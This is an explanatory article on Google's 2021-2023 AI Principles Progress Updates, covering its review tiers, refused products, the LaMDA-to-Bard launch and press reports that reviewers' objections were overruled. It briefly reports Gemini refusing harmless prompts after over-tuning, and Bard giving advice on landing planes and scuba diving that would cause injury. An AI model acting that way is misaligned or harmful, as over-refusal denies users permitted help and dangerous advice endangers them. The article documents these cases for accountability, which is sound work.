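# Google's AI Principles Progress Updates, 2021 to 2023

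## What the reports are and when they appeared

Google's AI Principles Progress Updates are the company's reports on how it applied its AI Principles, a charter for developing and using artificial intelligence that it published in June 2018. Google issued five, one for each year from 2019 to 2023. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions have the same structure, with a chapter on internal governance, one on research and tools, one on products, and one on Google's dealings with governments and standards bodies. The reports also grew longer, with the conclusion on page 16 of the 2021 edition and page 37 of the 2022 edition.

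### The AI Principles

The AI Principles followed a dispute inside Google over its contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage so that analysts could find objects faster. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull out, and some resigned. At the start of June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published the principles.

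Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) traces the charter to drafting that began in 2017, after earlier work on fairness in machine learning, and does not mention Maven. The two accounts are compatible, since drafting may well have started before the protest, and the protest would still explain the timing and the prominence of a clause on weapons.

The AI Principles have two parts. The first sets seven objectives for Google's AI:

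1. Be socially beneficial: the likely benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or belief.
3. Be built and tested for safety, with cautious design and, where appropriate, monitoring.
4. Be accountable to people, who should have ways to give feedback, get explanations and appeal.
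5. Incorporate privacy design principles, including control over how Google uses data.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with the other principles, which commits Google to limiting harmful or abusive applications.

The second part names four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The clause on overall harm lets Google proceed where it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, so it is closer to a weighing test than a ban. The clause on weapons covers technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It is debatable whether Maven would have fallen under it, because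 software that labels vehicles in a video is not itself a weapon, but its labels can inform a decision to strike.

The surveillance clause depends on norms that nobody had written down in one place. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) acknowledges that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and describes a pilot framework for deciding what does. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the exclusions with a caveat missing from the two previous editions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

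### How a project passed through review

Google checked projects against this charter through an internal assessment called an AI Principles review, which was part of a three-tier system. To see how the tiers fit together, suppose that in 2021 a team at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, wants to build a custom model that predicts which of a hospital group's patients will miss appointments.

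The first tier is the product team. According to Google's 2021 edition, these teams include specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety, who examine the model while their colleagues are still building it. Teams can also get help from outside the team. Google's mid-2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* mentions office hours with experts and "ProFair" testing, in which testers deliberately probe a system for unfair results.

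The second tier consists of review bodies, with the Responsible Innovation team at the centre. Google founded this team in 2018 with about half a dozen full-time employees. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper or partnership, and the central team also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. A separate Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects for privacy, the only check that applied to every project.

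Reviewers go through the AI Principles one by one and look for precedents in a library of earlier cases. They consult specialists about possible safeguards, and the product team changes its plans in response. In 2022 the central team adopted a more formal method, which Google describes in that year's edition. Reviewers treat risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They first estimate the risk without any safeguards, then match safeguards to it. They also count the harm of not launching, so if a diagnostic tool raises fairness concerns, they also consider the patients it could help.

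The hospital model would also go to specialised committees, two of which were in Google Cloud. Cloud's product committee examined its own AI products, assessed opportunities and harms under each principle, and drew up a plan to align the product with the principles. Its deal committee reviewed custom work for individual customers at an early stage, so it would review the hospital contract. All four of the deal committee's members, who were senior executives, had to agree. Because the project concerns health, it could also go to the Health Ethics Committee, which Google created in 2020 and staffed with experts in bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy and other fields. Google does not explain in the 2021 edition which committee prevails when a project falls under both.

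Google's 2021 edition already lists a review body for its Devices and Services division, but its mid-2022 post presents a dedicated process for consumer hardware as new that year. Perhaps Google formalized an informal arrangement.

At the top, the third tier is a group of senior executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). Its members rotate and come from the product, research and business sides of the company. It takes escalated cases, cases likely to set a precedent, and questions that affect several product areas, and it can turn a ruling on one project into a rule for the whole company. The council reviewed a tool for recognising celebrities' faces because it touched Google's general policy on facial recognition, whereas a routine hospital contract would probably never reach it.

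Google's mid-2022 post lists three possible review outcomes: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Typical conditions were further fairness testing or publishing a model card or data card, a short public document on the limits of a model or dataset. The 2022 edition, published some months later, lists approval, approval with recommendations, and "more holistic rework". It is unclear whether reviewers had stopped rejecting projects outright or Google had only softened the wording. Two years earlier, Google had stated plainly that the executive council could stop a project.

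The tiers changed over time. In its first progress post, in December 2018, Google described a responsible innovation team, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet (its parent company) and a council of executives. It also promised an external advisory group. The diagram in the 2021 edition doesn't include an external group, and everyone with a vote in the three tiers worked for Google. In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. In the 2023 edition, Google reports that it is increasingly integrating AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the process a large company uses to track legal, financial and operational risks.

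### Dates of publication

None of the three editions gives its day of publication, so the dates have to come from their contents and from other Google documents. The 2021 edition cites a software release from November 2021 and refers to plans for "next year", so it was written in the last weeks of 2021. The 2022 edition links to an Indian government paper from November 2022. Marian Croak, who led Google's research on responsible AI, and Jen Gennai, who directed Responsible Innovation, wrote on Google's blog on 11 January 2023 that the company had "recently" published the 2022 edition (*Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai 2023). The 2023 edition dates from no earlier than 9 December 2023, because it links to that day's announcement of a political deal on the European Union's AI Act. It still refers to 2024 as the future.

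The two earlier reports are easier to date. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes the charter as one year old, so it dates from mid-2019. In a mid-2021 blog post, Google dates the 2020 report to December 2020.

Between the reports, Google published shorter blog posts, usually around the middle of the year. The title of the 2023 post, *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, doesn't identify it as part of the series, but Google calls it "our midyear update" in the text. It was probably published in July 2023, because it refers to that month's expansion of Google's chatbot, Bard, to 40 languages as past and to the August security conference DEFCON as upcoming.

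The name changed after the 2023 edition. Google (2024) published an update on AI responsibility in 2024, though it is unclear whether the company counted it as a yearly report. Google published its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) in February 2025 and its next *Progress Report* (2026) in February 2026. Richardson and King (2026) announced the 2026 report for the company in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, dated 18 February.

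| Date | Document | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Google's six-month blog post | Written six months after the AI Principles |
| Mid-2019 | Google's 1-year report | Written one year after the AI Principles |
| 2019 | Blog post | Google's later posts list it |
| Mid-2020 | Google's 2020 blog post | Written two years after the AI Principles |
| December 2020 | Google's 2020 report | The mid-2021 post gives the month |
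| Mid-2021 | Google's 2021 blog post | Written three years after the AI Principles |
| November 2021 or soon after | Google's 2021 edition | Cites a software release of November 2021 |
| Mid-2022 | Google's 2022 blog post | Mentions an event in May 2022 as past |
| Between November 2022 and 11 January 2023 | Google's 2022 edition | Links to a paper of November 2022; "recently" published by 11 January |
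| Probably July 2023 | Google's 2023 blog post | Falls between Bard's July expansion and DEFCON in August |
| 9 December 2023 or soon after | Google's 2023 edition | Links to the EU announcement of that day |
| 2024 | Google's responsibility update | Year only |
| February 2025 | Google's Responsible AI Progress Report | Printed on the report |
| February 2026 | Google's 2026 report | Printed on the report |

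### The promise of a yearly report

Google's commitment to a schedule became firmer over time, though not steadily. In the mid-2020 post, Google spoke only of "regular updates". A year later it wrote that it shared updates "each year". The conclusion of the 2021 edition said only that the company "will continue to share progress reports", without naming an interval. Google introduced the 2023 edition as the "5th edition of our annual AI Principles progress report" and offered it as "consistent transparency".

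Google made its most exact promise of further reports in a statement that Tulsee Doshi submitted on 1 November 2023 to a forum on AI convened by US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. In *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (2023), Doshi wrote that the company would keep reporting through its "annual, year-end AI Principles Progress Update", which it supplemented with a short midyear look at its progress. Google had used almost the same words in its July post.

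Google kept its promise of a yearly report but soon missed the year-end schedule. The 2023 edition arrived on time, about six weeks or slightly more after Doshi's statement. Google published no year-end report in 2024. The next full report came in February 2025, about fourteen months after the 2023 edition, and the one after that also came in February. The fourteen-month gap was shorter than the one between the 2019 and December 2020 reports, which was roughly eighteen months. The three editions from 2021 to 2023 came about a year apart, the steadiest stretch before the change of name.

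The fifth edition was the last to be titled AI Principles Progress Update, but Google treats the series as unbroken. In the post that accompanied *Responsible AI*, its 2025 report, the company states that it has published an annual transparency report since 2019. This is true if the February reports are counted under the years they review, 2024 and 2025. The newer format is structured differently, however. Google organized the 2025 report around the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

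In the same month, February 2025, Google replaced the charter's seven objectives with three broad principles of bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Principles.design's *Google AI Principles*, a third-party copy, reproduces them. The second still covers human oversight, testing and privacy. Google dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including the clauses on weapons and surveillance, so the 2023 edition is the last Progress Update to measure the company against that list.

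## The 2021 and 2022 editions: products refused, restricted or delayed

Google describes only a few launch decisions in depth in these two editions. The refusals in the 2021 edition come mostly from Google Cloud and date from 2018 to 2020. The main decisions in the 2022 edition concern generative models that Google had built but was largely withholding from the public. Google began to reverse that policy within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

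### Creditworthiness

A model that predicts who will repay a loan learns from past lending, so it can learn the prejudices of past lenders. Google had treated credit as a fairness concern since 2017, according to its 2021 edition. In 2019, Cloud's product committee decided against building a creditworthiness product. The committee concluded that, with the technology and data available then, the product could disadvantage people by gender or race, which would conflict with the principle on unfair bias. It reviewed the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

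Cloud's deal committee reviewed customers' requests for custom models and declined many of them during 2020. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks. The pause was still in force when Google published the 2021 edition.

Reuters had reported much of this in September 2021, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal (2021). A year earlier, a financial services company had approached Cloud, suggesting that AI could judge borrowers better than existing methods. Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold, but in October 2020 the deal committee voted unanimously against the project and adopted the wider pause. It had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company. The committee told the sales team that Cloud hoped to build credit applications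 someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

The two accounts agree on the outcome and the reason but differ on who decided. Reuters describes a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google describes four senior executives. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) also mentions engineers and social scientists as committee members. Perhaps four executives voted and the others advised them, or Google shrank the committee during 2021. Google says it declined "many" of the credit proposals, so it may have accepted some before the pause.

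Reuters got its account from Google staff, so the article mainly adds detail rather than independent confirmation. This is still the best evidence in either edition that reviewers could stop something the business wanted.

### Facial recognition and emotion

A general-purpose facial recognition API lets customers submit photographs to find or identify the people in them. A shop could use it to spot known shoplifters, and a police force could use the same service to identify protesters. In 2018 Cloud's reviewers proposed not offering one until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The ATRC agreed and advised Cloud to build narrower products.

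The first of these was Celebrity Recognition, which identifies famous people in professionally produced media. Media companies wanted it to index their archives. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies. BSR warned that customers could repurpose the tool for surveillance, according to Google's 2020 report, and the product team adopted its recommendations. These included defining "celebrity" narrowly, limiting access to vetted customers, and giving celebrities ways to opt out and complain. Customers cannot add anyone to the list of celebrities, even for private use, which prevents the most obvious way of using the tool for surveillance.

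In 2018, Google objected to selling an unrestricted facial recognition tool to other organizations, not to all uses of the technology. Its 2020 report also describes Face Match, a feature of the Nest Hub Max home display that recognizes members of a household. Google shipped the feature switched off by default, and after setup the device matches faces without sending images to Google.

Reuters also reported that the ATRC held back new services that read emotions in 2020, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Google left this decision out of the 2021 edition. Since 2015, Cloud had offered a service that sorted photos of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2021 its product committee put that service under review and blocked 13 planned additions, including embarrassment and contentment. It was considering a replacement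 that would describe movements such as smiling without interpreting them.

In the 2021 edition, Google mentions only that reviews of "affective technologies" had increased and that it was piloting a framework for them. Kahn describes another refusal missing from the edition. A customer wanted software to judge support-line callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, and Google declined because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias. By leaving out these cases, Google understated how much it was refusing, but also avoided telling readers that a product already on the market was in doubt.

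### Large language models and Timnit Gebru's departure

Google dates only one ATRC ruling to 2021 in that year's edition. It concerns large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce and interpret language. The council decided that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. The ruling did not specify what a model had to demonstrate to pass. Google was already using a language model, BERT, to help power search (Fortune, 2020), and the edition does not explain whether the rule applied to models already in use.

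The 2021 edition also lists changes Google made after "a prominent researcher left Google". This was Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Google ordered her to retract the paper and then forced her out. Google said she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her.

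Afterwards Google revised its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent. It appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff retention team. It also brought dozens of research and technical teams into one organization, which was growing to 200 experts by the end of 2021. Fortune (2021) reported in February of that year that Marian Croak would oversee the Ethical AI team along with staff from other fairness teams.

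Google does not mention the paper in the edition, so readers cannot tell whether the changes addressed the original dispute. A more consistent review process could still block a paper that criticizes Google's technology.

### Imagen and Parti

Imagen and Parti are models that turn a written description into a picture. AI Principles reviewers recognized that the models could produce deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked the models from generating people, even in early tests by its own employees. Google writes in the 2022 edition that those employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could generate people.

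Researchers then looked for a safe way to loosen the ban. They generated 20,000 synthetic images of human faces and tested whether existing classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google reports that one face classifier worked well on generated images. The team began to allow pictures of people, such as a cartoon of a doctor, as long as no face looked photorealistic. Google gives no error rate for the filter. Even a 1% miss rate would let through 10,000 of every million lifelike faces.

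The filter reduced the risk of deepfakes but did not address stereotypes. In small internal assessments, Google found that Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to depict professions in line with Western gender stereotypes. Human evaluators also preferred its pictures significantly more often when they contained no people. Google had trained the part of the model that processes the prompt on large amounts of uncurated web data, and Imagen had inherited the biases in that data. Google decided not to release Imagen for public use without further safeguards.

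Google said in November 2022 that it was adding a limited Imagen demo to AI Test Kitchen, an app that let the public try its experimental models, according to Gizmodo's *From Generative Images and Video to Responsible AI* (2022). Google's case study does not mention the demo, and "not released" evidently meant that there was no open access.

The 2022 edition has three case studies, and only the one on Imagen and Parti is about a withheld release. Another covers a dataset of Wikipedia biographies that tests whether translation software gets people's gender right. Researchers using it found that models that consider the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translate one sentence at a time. The reviewers recommended publishing a data card, which Google had already listed among its releases in the 2021 edition.

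The remaining case study covers the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a set of ten shades developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. Google uses it to check whether products work for people with darker skin. The previous industry standard had six shades and skewed towards lighter skin, because a dermatologist had designed it to assess sensitivity to ultraviolet light. Both case studies describe useful work, but neither involved a hard choice about whether to launch a product.

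### LaMDA and the arrival of Bard

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's model for chatbots. By the 2022 edition, it had been through eleven AI Principles reviews. The ATRC completed two reviews of it in 2022, though Google does not say whether these count among the eleven. Google was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in the model. Gizmodo recalled that one Google researcher had already come to believe LaMDA was sentient.

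The ATRC decided to put development, testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market". Google let a limited number of outsiders try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen. O'Brien (2023) reports that a Google vice president of research defended this caution in November 2022, saying an uncontrolled release would not be responsible.

Executives also had a commercial reason to wait. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The two motives were compatible, since a chatbot that gives convincing but wrong answers can hurt both its users and its maker. But a company that waits to protect its reputation has less reason to wait once a rival threatens its main business.

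OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within nine days, Pichai had decided to get a slate of AI products ready immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then had to persuade the ATRC to abandon its usual caution.

An earlier New York Times report, from January 2023 and mostly reprinted by Deccan Herald, drew on an internal slide presentation. The ATRC met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to discuss Google's plans, and Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Its priorities for a version of search with chatbot features were getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them.

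The Times also described a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly. Google would find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

On 11 January 2023, about a month after the ATRC's meeting, Croak and Gennai wrote that the 2022 edition showed how the company made tough decisions about what to launch. They did not mention faster reviews. On 6 February, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Trusted testers got access first, and Pichai promised a wider release in the coming weeks. The public version ran on a smaller, optimized LaMDA, according to Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Google launched Bard after overruling an internal risk assessment, according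 to press reports summarized by Rowe (2023) in *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*.

Google's claim of caution is accurate for most of 2022, when it held LaMDA back. The timing suggests that competition, rather than a result from the reviews, ended the delay. A year of testing may have made the model safer, and starting with trusted testers may itself have been cautious. But Google never published what the ATRC had required of LaMDA, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bard met those requirements.

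### How reviewers assessed risk and surveillance

Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team in 2022. It calls the team's move into the Office of Compliance and Integrity a "milestone moment" that would centralize governance across its products. The move may have given reviewers more authority or tied their work more closely to legal compliance. Google does not say whether the move changed who could stop a launch.

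The team's new risk method borrowed from that office's practices, and Google aligned it with upcoming American and European rules. The method multiplies a harm's magnitude by its likelihood and frequency. For example, an image generator's harms could be scored from 1 to 5 on each factor (Google publishes no scale, so these numbers are invented). A lifelike fake of a real person might score 5 for magnitude, 2 for likelihood and 2 for frequency, which gives 20. Stereotyped pictures of nurses and engineers might score 2, 5 and 5, which gives 50. The milder harm is the larger risk because it is so common. These are the scores before any safeguards. A face filter would lower the first score and leave the second unchanged, much as happened with Imagen.

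To help reviewers spot harms, Google compiled a taxonomy of them from academic research, government and nonprofit documents, and hundreds of its own analyses.

Counting the harm of not launching is reasonable but easy to exploit, because almost any product would help someone. Google doesn't explain how to weigh that benefit against the risk score or what score is too high. The creditworthiness decision, which predates the method, shows that a potential benefit didn't guarantee approval. Google declined to build the product even though it hoped AI would one day widen access to credit.

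For the surveillance clause, reviewers needed a different tool. Google worked with its own human rights team and BSR to identify the minimum norms that any acceptable use must meet, which were legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. It then piloted a framework with three steps:

1. **Review the end use.** Reviewers ask whether the surveillance targets particular people or sweeps in everyone, where it takes place, and what data it collects.
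2. **Review the user.** This could be a government, another public body, a company or an individual. Circumstances matter too: contact tracing in a pandemic might justify government monitoring that would be less acceptable in normal times.
3. **Determine the impacts and choose safeguards.** A contract might require the customer to blur faces, for example. Google may also train operators or have an independent organization track how the customer uses the technology.

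Google used the framework to review Dynamic World, a dataset that applies machine learning to satellite imagery to measure land cover and land use in near real time. Google doesn't publish the reviewers' answers, but one can still see how the steps apply. The intended end use is environmental and social research. The data describe land rather than individuals, although frequent monitoring could still expose how a particular community uses its land. Anyone can use the dataset and the model, because Google released both under open licences. This limits the third step, since Google cannot vet users as it does for Celebrity Recognition.

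The reviewers concluded that the social benefit outweighed the potential for harm. According to Google's mid-2022 post, they consulted BSR and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, and designed several safeguards with the product team. Google does not name the safeguards.

The 2022 edition does not discuss a harder case, software that Google Cloud considered building to detect whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment. Google was wary of building it. Kahn reports that Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, worried that managers could use the software to obstruct a union drive and that a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents in public spaces. The intended use is plainly good but the possible misuse is serious, so the risk depends largely on the customer.

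## The 2023 edition: reviewing generative AI as it was released

In the 2022 edition, Google explained why it was keeping its image generator and chatbot model largely away from the public. A year later it had put generative AI into search, advertising tools, cloud services and its own chatbot. Google reports that it conducted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, and that most dealt with turning research models into products and features. Reviewers were now mainly deciding which safeguards a product needed before release.

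The 2023 edition names no project that Google refused. The 2021 edition named the creditworthiness product and the general-purpose facial recognition API, and the 2022 edition named Imagen. Google may still have refused projects without reporting them, as it did with the emotion-reading services it left out of the 2021 edition. Google writes that it releases generative AI to the public only after a product has "incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". So product teams had to meet the reviewers' conditions, but it is unclear whether reviewers could still reject a product outright.

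### What the reviews covered

Google says it reviewed every generative AI project and paid particular attention to nine areas:

- health and fitness
- money, schooling and jobs
- projects involving governments
- surveillance, and biometrics such as facial recognition
- systems that recommend, rank or personalize content
- technology that critical infrastructure depends on
- the environment
- projects with a social impact
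- wearables, ambient computing and affective technology (which reads or responds to emotions)

Several of these areas, including credit and emotion recognition, had already caused trouble. Google does not explain what extra checks projects in the nine areas faced.

Before launch, Google carried out an AI Principles review, technical safety tests, and standard privacy and security reviews. Google compared early designs with current law, upcoming legislation, industry standards and the AI Principles. If a design had a problem, the product team could add filters or keep refining the model. Google also collected feedback from more than 1,000 employees in 39 countries and regions, and passed it to the teams automating adversarial testing.

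Google also wrote one policy on what its generative products must not produce, including hate speech, gore, phishing messages and help with obtaining dangerous goods. The policy makes exceptions for material with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. Such a policy makes testing easier because testers can write prompts meant to draw out forbidden content and count how often they succeed. It works less well for harms that appear only across many outputs, such as an image generator nearly always drawing nurses as women, because no single picture breaks a rule.

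Google released many products in stages. Search Generative Experience, which puts AI-written overviews into search results, began as an experiment in Search Labs and later reached more than 120 countries and territories. Google trained it not to adopt a persona and set stricter limits for teenagers on subjects such as bullying and illegal substances. Google gave a small group of Cloud customers access to Med-PaLM 2, a model for medical questions. It planned to let selected customers and safety experts try Gemini Ultra, the largest of its new Gemini models, before a wider release in early 2024.

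Google described a precursor to this approach in the 2022 edition. It was exploring a framework for "responsible externalization", which would let outsiders examine a model without giving everyone unrestricted access.

### Photorealistic images of people

In 2022 Google allowed Imagen to generate images of people only if no face looked photorealistic. In 2023 reviewers weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators, who could use lifelike pictures to promote their work. Google reports that the reviewers agreed to make the technology available, subject to strict testing and guardrails such as safety classifiers and filters.

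The new rule made filtering harder because filters could no longer simply block every lifelike face they recognized. They had to allow most lifelike faces and block the harmful ones, although a deepfake and an advertisement can look equally realistic. The difference often depends on whom the picture shows and how someone uses it, which a filter cannot always determine from the image. Google gives no test results for the new filters.

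Google added a second safeguard, a watermark called SynthID, for a limited number of Cloud customers using Imagen. Doshi explains that the tool hides a signal in an image's pixels, and a detector estimates the likelihood that Imagen made the image. This can help expose fakes but does not prevent people from making them. According to Doshi, the method is not infallible but remained accurate in internal tests after common edits to the images.

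In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of images of people in Gemini, formerly Bard, after users complained about historically inaccurate pictures. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explaining that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases "that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

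The first fault looks like an overcorrection of a problem from 2022, when Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin. Neither fault was a deepfake, the main danger Google discusses in the 2023 edition. The version of Bard documented there produced only text, so the image feature came later, and Google may have reviewed it separately. Whatever review it had, testing did not prevent a fault that ordinary users noticed.

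### Universal Dubbing

Universal Dubbing is an AI service that dubs a video and changes the speaker's lip movements to match the new soundtrack. Someone could use the same technology to make a politician appear to say almost anything. However, Google reports that in research with partners at the University of Arizona, non-native English speakers learned a language faster when they watched realistic, automatically dubbed videos.

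Reviewers approved the service for research and education, with strict controls on access. Google added guardrails against misuse as it expanded the service, and kept access limited to authorized partners.

Of the decisions in the edition, this one has the clearest link between risk, benefit and restriction. A university that dubs its own lectures has little reason to forge a speech, and Google can vet it beforehand, much as it vets customers for Celebrity Recognition. The expansion is harder to assess. The Arizona research supports using the service to teach languages but not, for example, to dub advertisements. Google does not explain how a partner qualifies, whether later partners also had to work in education, or how much faster the students learned.

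### Lookout and perceived gender

Lookout is an Android app that uses a phone's camera to help people who are blind or have low vision. In 2023 Google added a feature that describes a photograph in detail and answers questions about it. Google had to decide whether the feature should mention the gender of people in the picture. Leaving gender out withholds information that sighted people usually get at a glance. But appearance can mislead, and a wrong guess can be hurtful, particularly to trans and non-binary people. Google presents this as a conflict between its principles on social benefit and unfair bias.

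The team decided to leave gender out of the caption. The app might describe "a person in a red coat next to a bicycle", and if the user asks about the person's gender, the model gives its best guess from visual cues. The team developed the feature with feedback from blind and low-vision people and from trans and non-binary people. In later tests, users found the approach useful and respectful.

This solution reduces wrong guesses but still lets users ask. It does little for the person in the photograph, who has no say in whether the model guesses. In its unusually frank account of Lookout, Google admits that the model will still make mistakes and that blind users must ask for details that sighted people get effortlessly.

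### What Google disclosed about Bard

Google covers Bard in a short case study and in a system card at the end of the edition. The card was part of a pilot and describes Bard as of December 2023, when it ran on the Gemini Pro model. Google wrote the card for non-technical readers, including auditors, policymakers and journalists.

According to the card, Google trained Gemini Pro on public web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, and filtered out harmful and low-quality material. It then fine-tuned the model with example answers and human feedback to make it more helpful and reduce harmful and false answers. These goals can conflict, since a chatbot could avoid harmful answers by refusing every question, but it would not be helpful.

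Google's AI Principles team reviewed Bard and assessed its risks. It recommended more adversarial testing and more "dogfooding", in which employees use a product before customers do, both focused on safety, accountability and inclusion. According to the card, this work prepared Bard for its first experimental release, and other teams helped ensure that suitable safeguards were in place before launch.

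To test those safeguards, Google's teams wrote large sets of hostile prompts and prompts on sensitive subjects, and measured how often Bard gave an unsafe answer. The Trust and Safety team then checked whether that rate met the launch goals.

Google publishes neither its actual rates nor its goals. It reports only that its measures dealt with "a majority" (which could be anywhere from 51% to 99%) of the harmful text cases it had identified in Gemini Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

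People also tested Bard by hand. Doshi writes that hundreds of Google employees volunteered to try to make Bard break its policies before release. Testers also looked for answers that might make Bard seem human, and Google then restricted Bard's use of "I".

Some of the safeguards work inside the system, such as filters that block forbidden content. Many others are for the user:

- a clear statement that Bard is an AI service
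- advice to double-check its answers
- a "Google it" button for looking things up
- buttons for reporting bad answers
- a warning not to rely on Bard for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice

These measures rely partly on users to catch errors. That is reasonable for a party plan, one of Google's suggested uses, but much less so when users cannot recognize a dangerous answer.

In a confidentiality note at the end of the card, Google calls its overall safety strategy and its classifiers "highly confidential" and withholds the model's size, training methods and computing power, citing both security and competition. The security argument is convincing for classifiers, since someone who knows how a filter works can find ways around it. It is weaker for failure rates, because knowing that the overall rate is 2% would help an attacker very little.

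Google also gives two dates for Bard's launch, "early 2023" in the case study and an "initial launch in May" elsewhere in the edition. Bard opened to the public on 21 March. The second date may refer to Google's May developer conference, where the company announced an expansion to 180 countries, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. The difference matters because the dispute over Bard's review concerns a decision Google made in March.

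### The dispute over Bard's review

In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google had launched Bard over its reviewers' objections. The article drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, according to Android Authority (2023). In February an employee had written in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to Endicott's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

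Schoon recounts in *Googlers say Bard AI is ‘useless’* that one employee found that, when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave instructions that would lead to a crash. Another said Bard's scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Google had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Other employees thought the safety checks were adequate and considered Bard safer than rival chatbots.

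The most serious claim, reported by Bloomberg, was that Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, overruled a risk assessment in March in which team members had found that Bard was not ready. The New York Times reported the same month that she had softened the reviewers' objections.

In 2024 an anonymous former high-level employee gave Fox Business a similar account, alleging that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to leadership. Google replied that these "old claims" came from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The earlier articles relied on more sources, though the same person may have spoken to several outlets.

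Gennai told Bloomberg that others had shared in the decision. A group of senior leaders had "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers, as Endicott reports. Gennai also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that review steps were not typical for demos, according to Fox Business. Google told Bloomberg that it was still investing in the teams that apply the AI Principles.

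These replies address who made the decision and how much review an experiment needed, without denying that reviewers objected. Gennai's defence on the second point is hard to reconcile with the ATRC's ruling, reported in the 2021 edition, that Google should not launch a large language model without a full AI Principles review. Google published no exception for experiments. A trial with selected testers might count as research, but Bard was open to the public by late March.

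Gennai has a stronger case on the first point. Google had designed its review system so that senior executives settled difficult cases, and they could reasonably accept a risk that reviewers would not, provided they had read the original objections. If they saw only a softened version, the review had failed in its main job of telling them what the reviewers had found.

Press reports also give rare figures for Google's launch standards. Gennai reportedly said that Google "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, but that products had to reach 100% in areas such as child safety. Gennai also suggested that a faster launch might require some compromises, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. It is unclear what the percentages measure, so they cannot supply the information missing from the system card.

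Google does not mention the dispute in the 2023 edition. It confirms that a review took place, and the safeguards it lists resemble the conditions the senior leaders reportedly set. It does not disclose whether any reviewer opposed the launch, who approved it, or what happened to the warnings about dangerous advice. Google's account and the press reports could both be accurate if reviewers objected, leaders approved Bard with conditions, and Google published only the conditions.

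### Changes to the review team

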